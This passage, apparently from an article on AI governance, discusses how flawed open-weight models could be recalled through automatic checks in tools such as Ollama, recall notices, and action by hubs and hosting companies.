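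The checks would have to run automatically. Maruseac points out that tools such as Ollama can download a model in the background the first time a user runs a program that needs it. Many of those users will never type a verification command, but they would see a recall notice if Ollama displayed one.

A recall notice does not stop people who want a model because of its flaw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* identifies distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after release. A hub can make a recalled model harder to find, and a hosting company can stop serving it.
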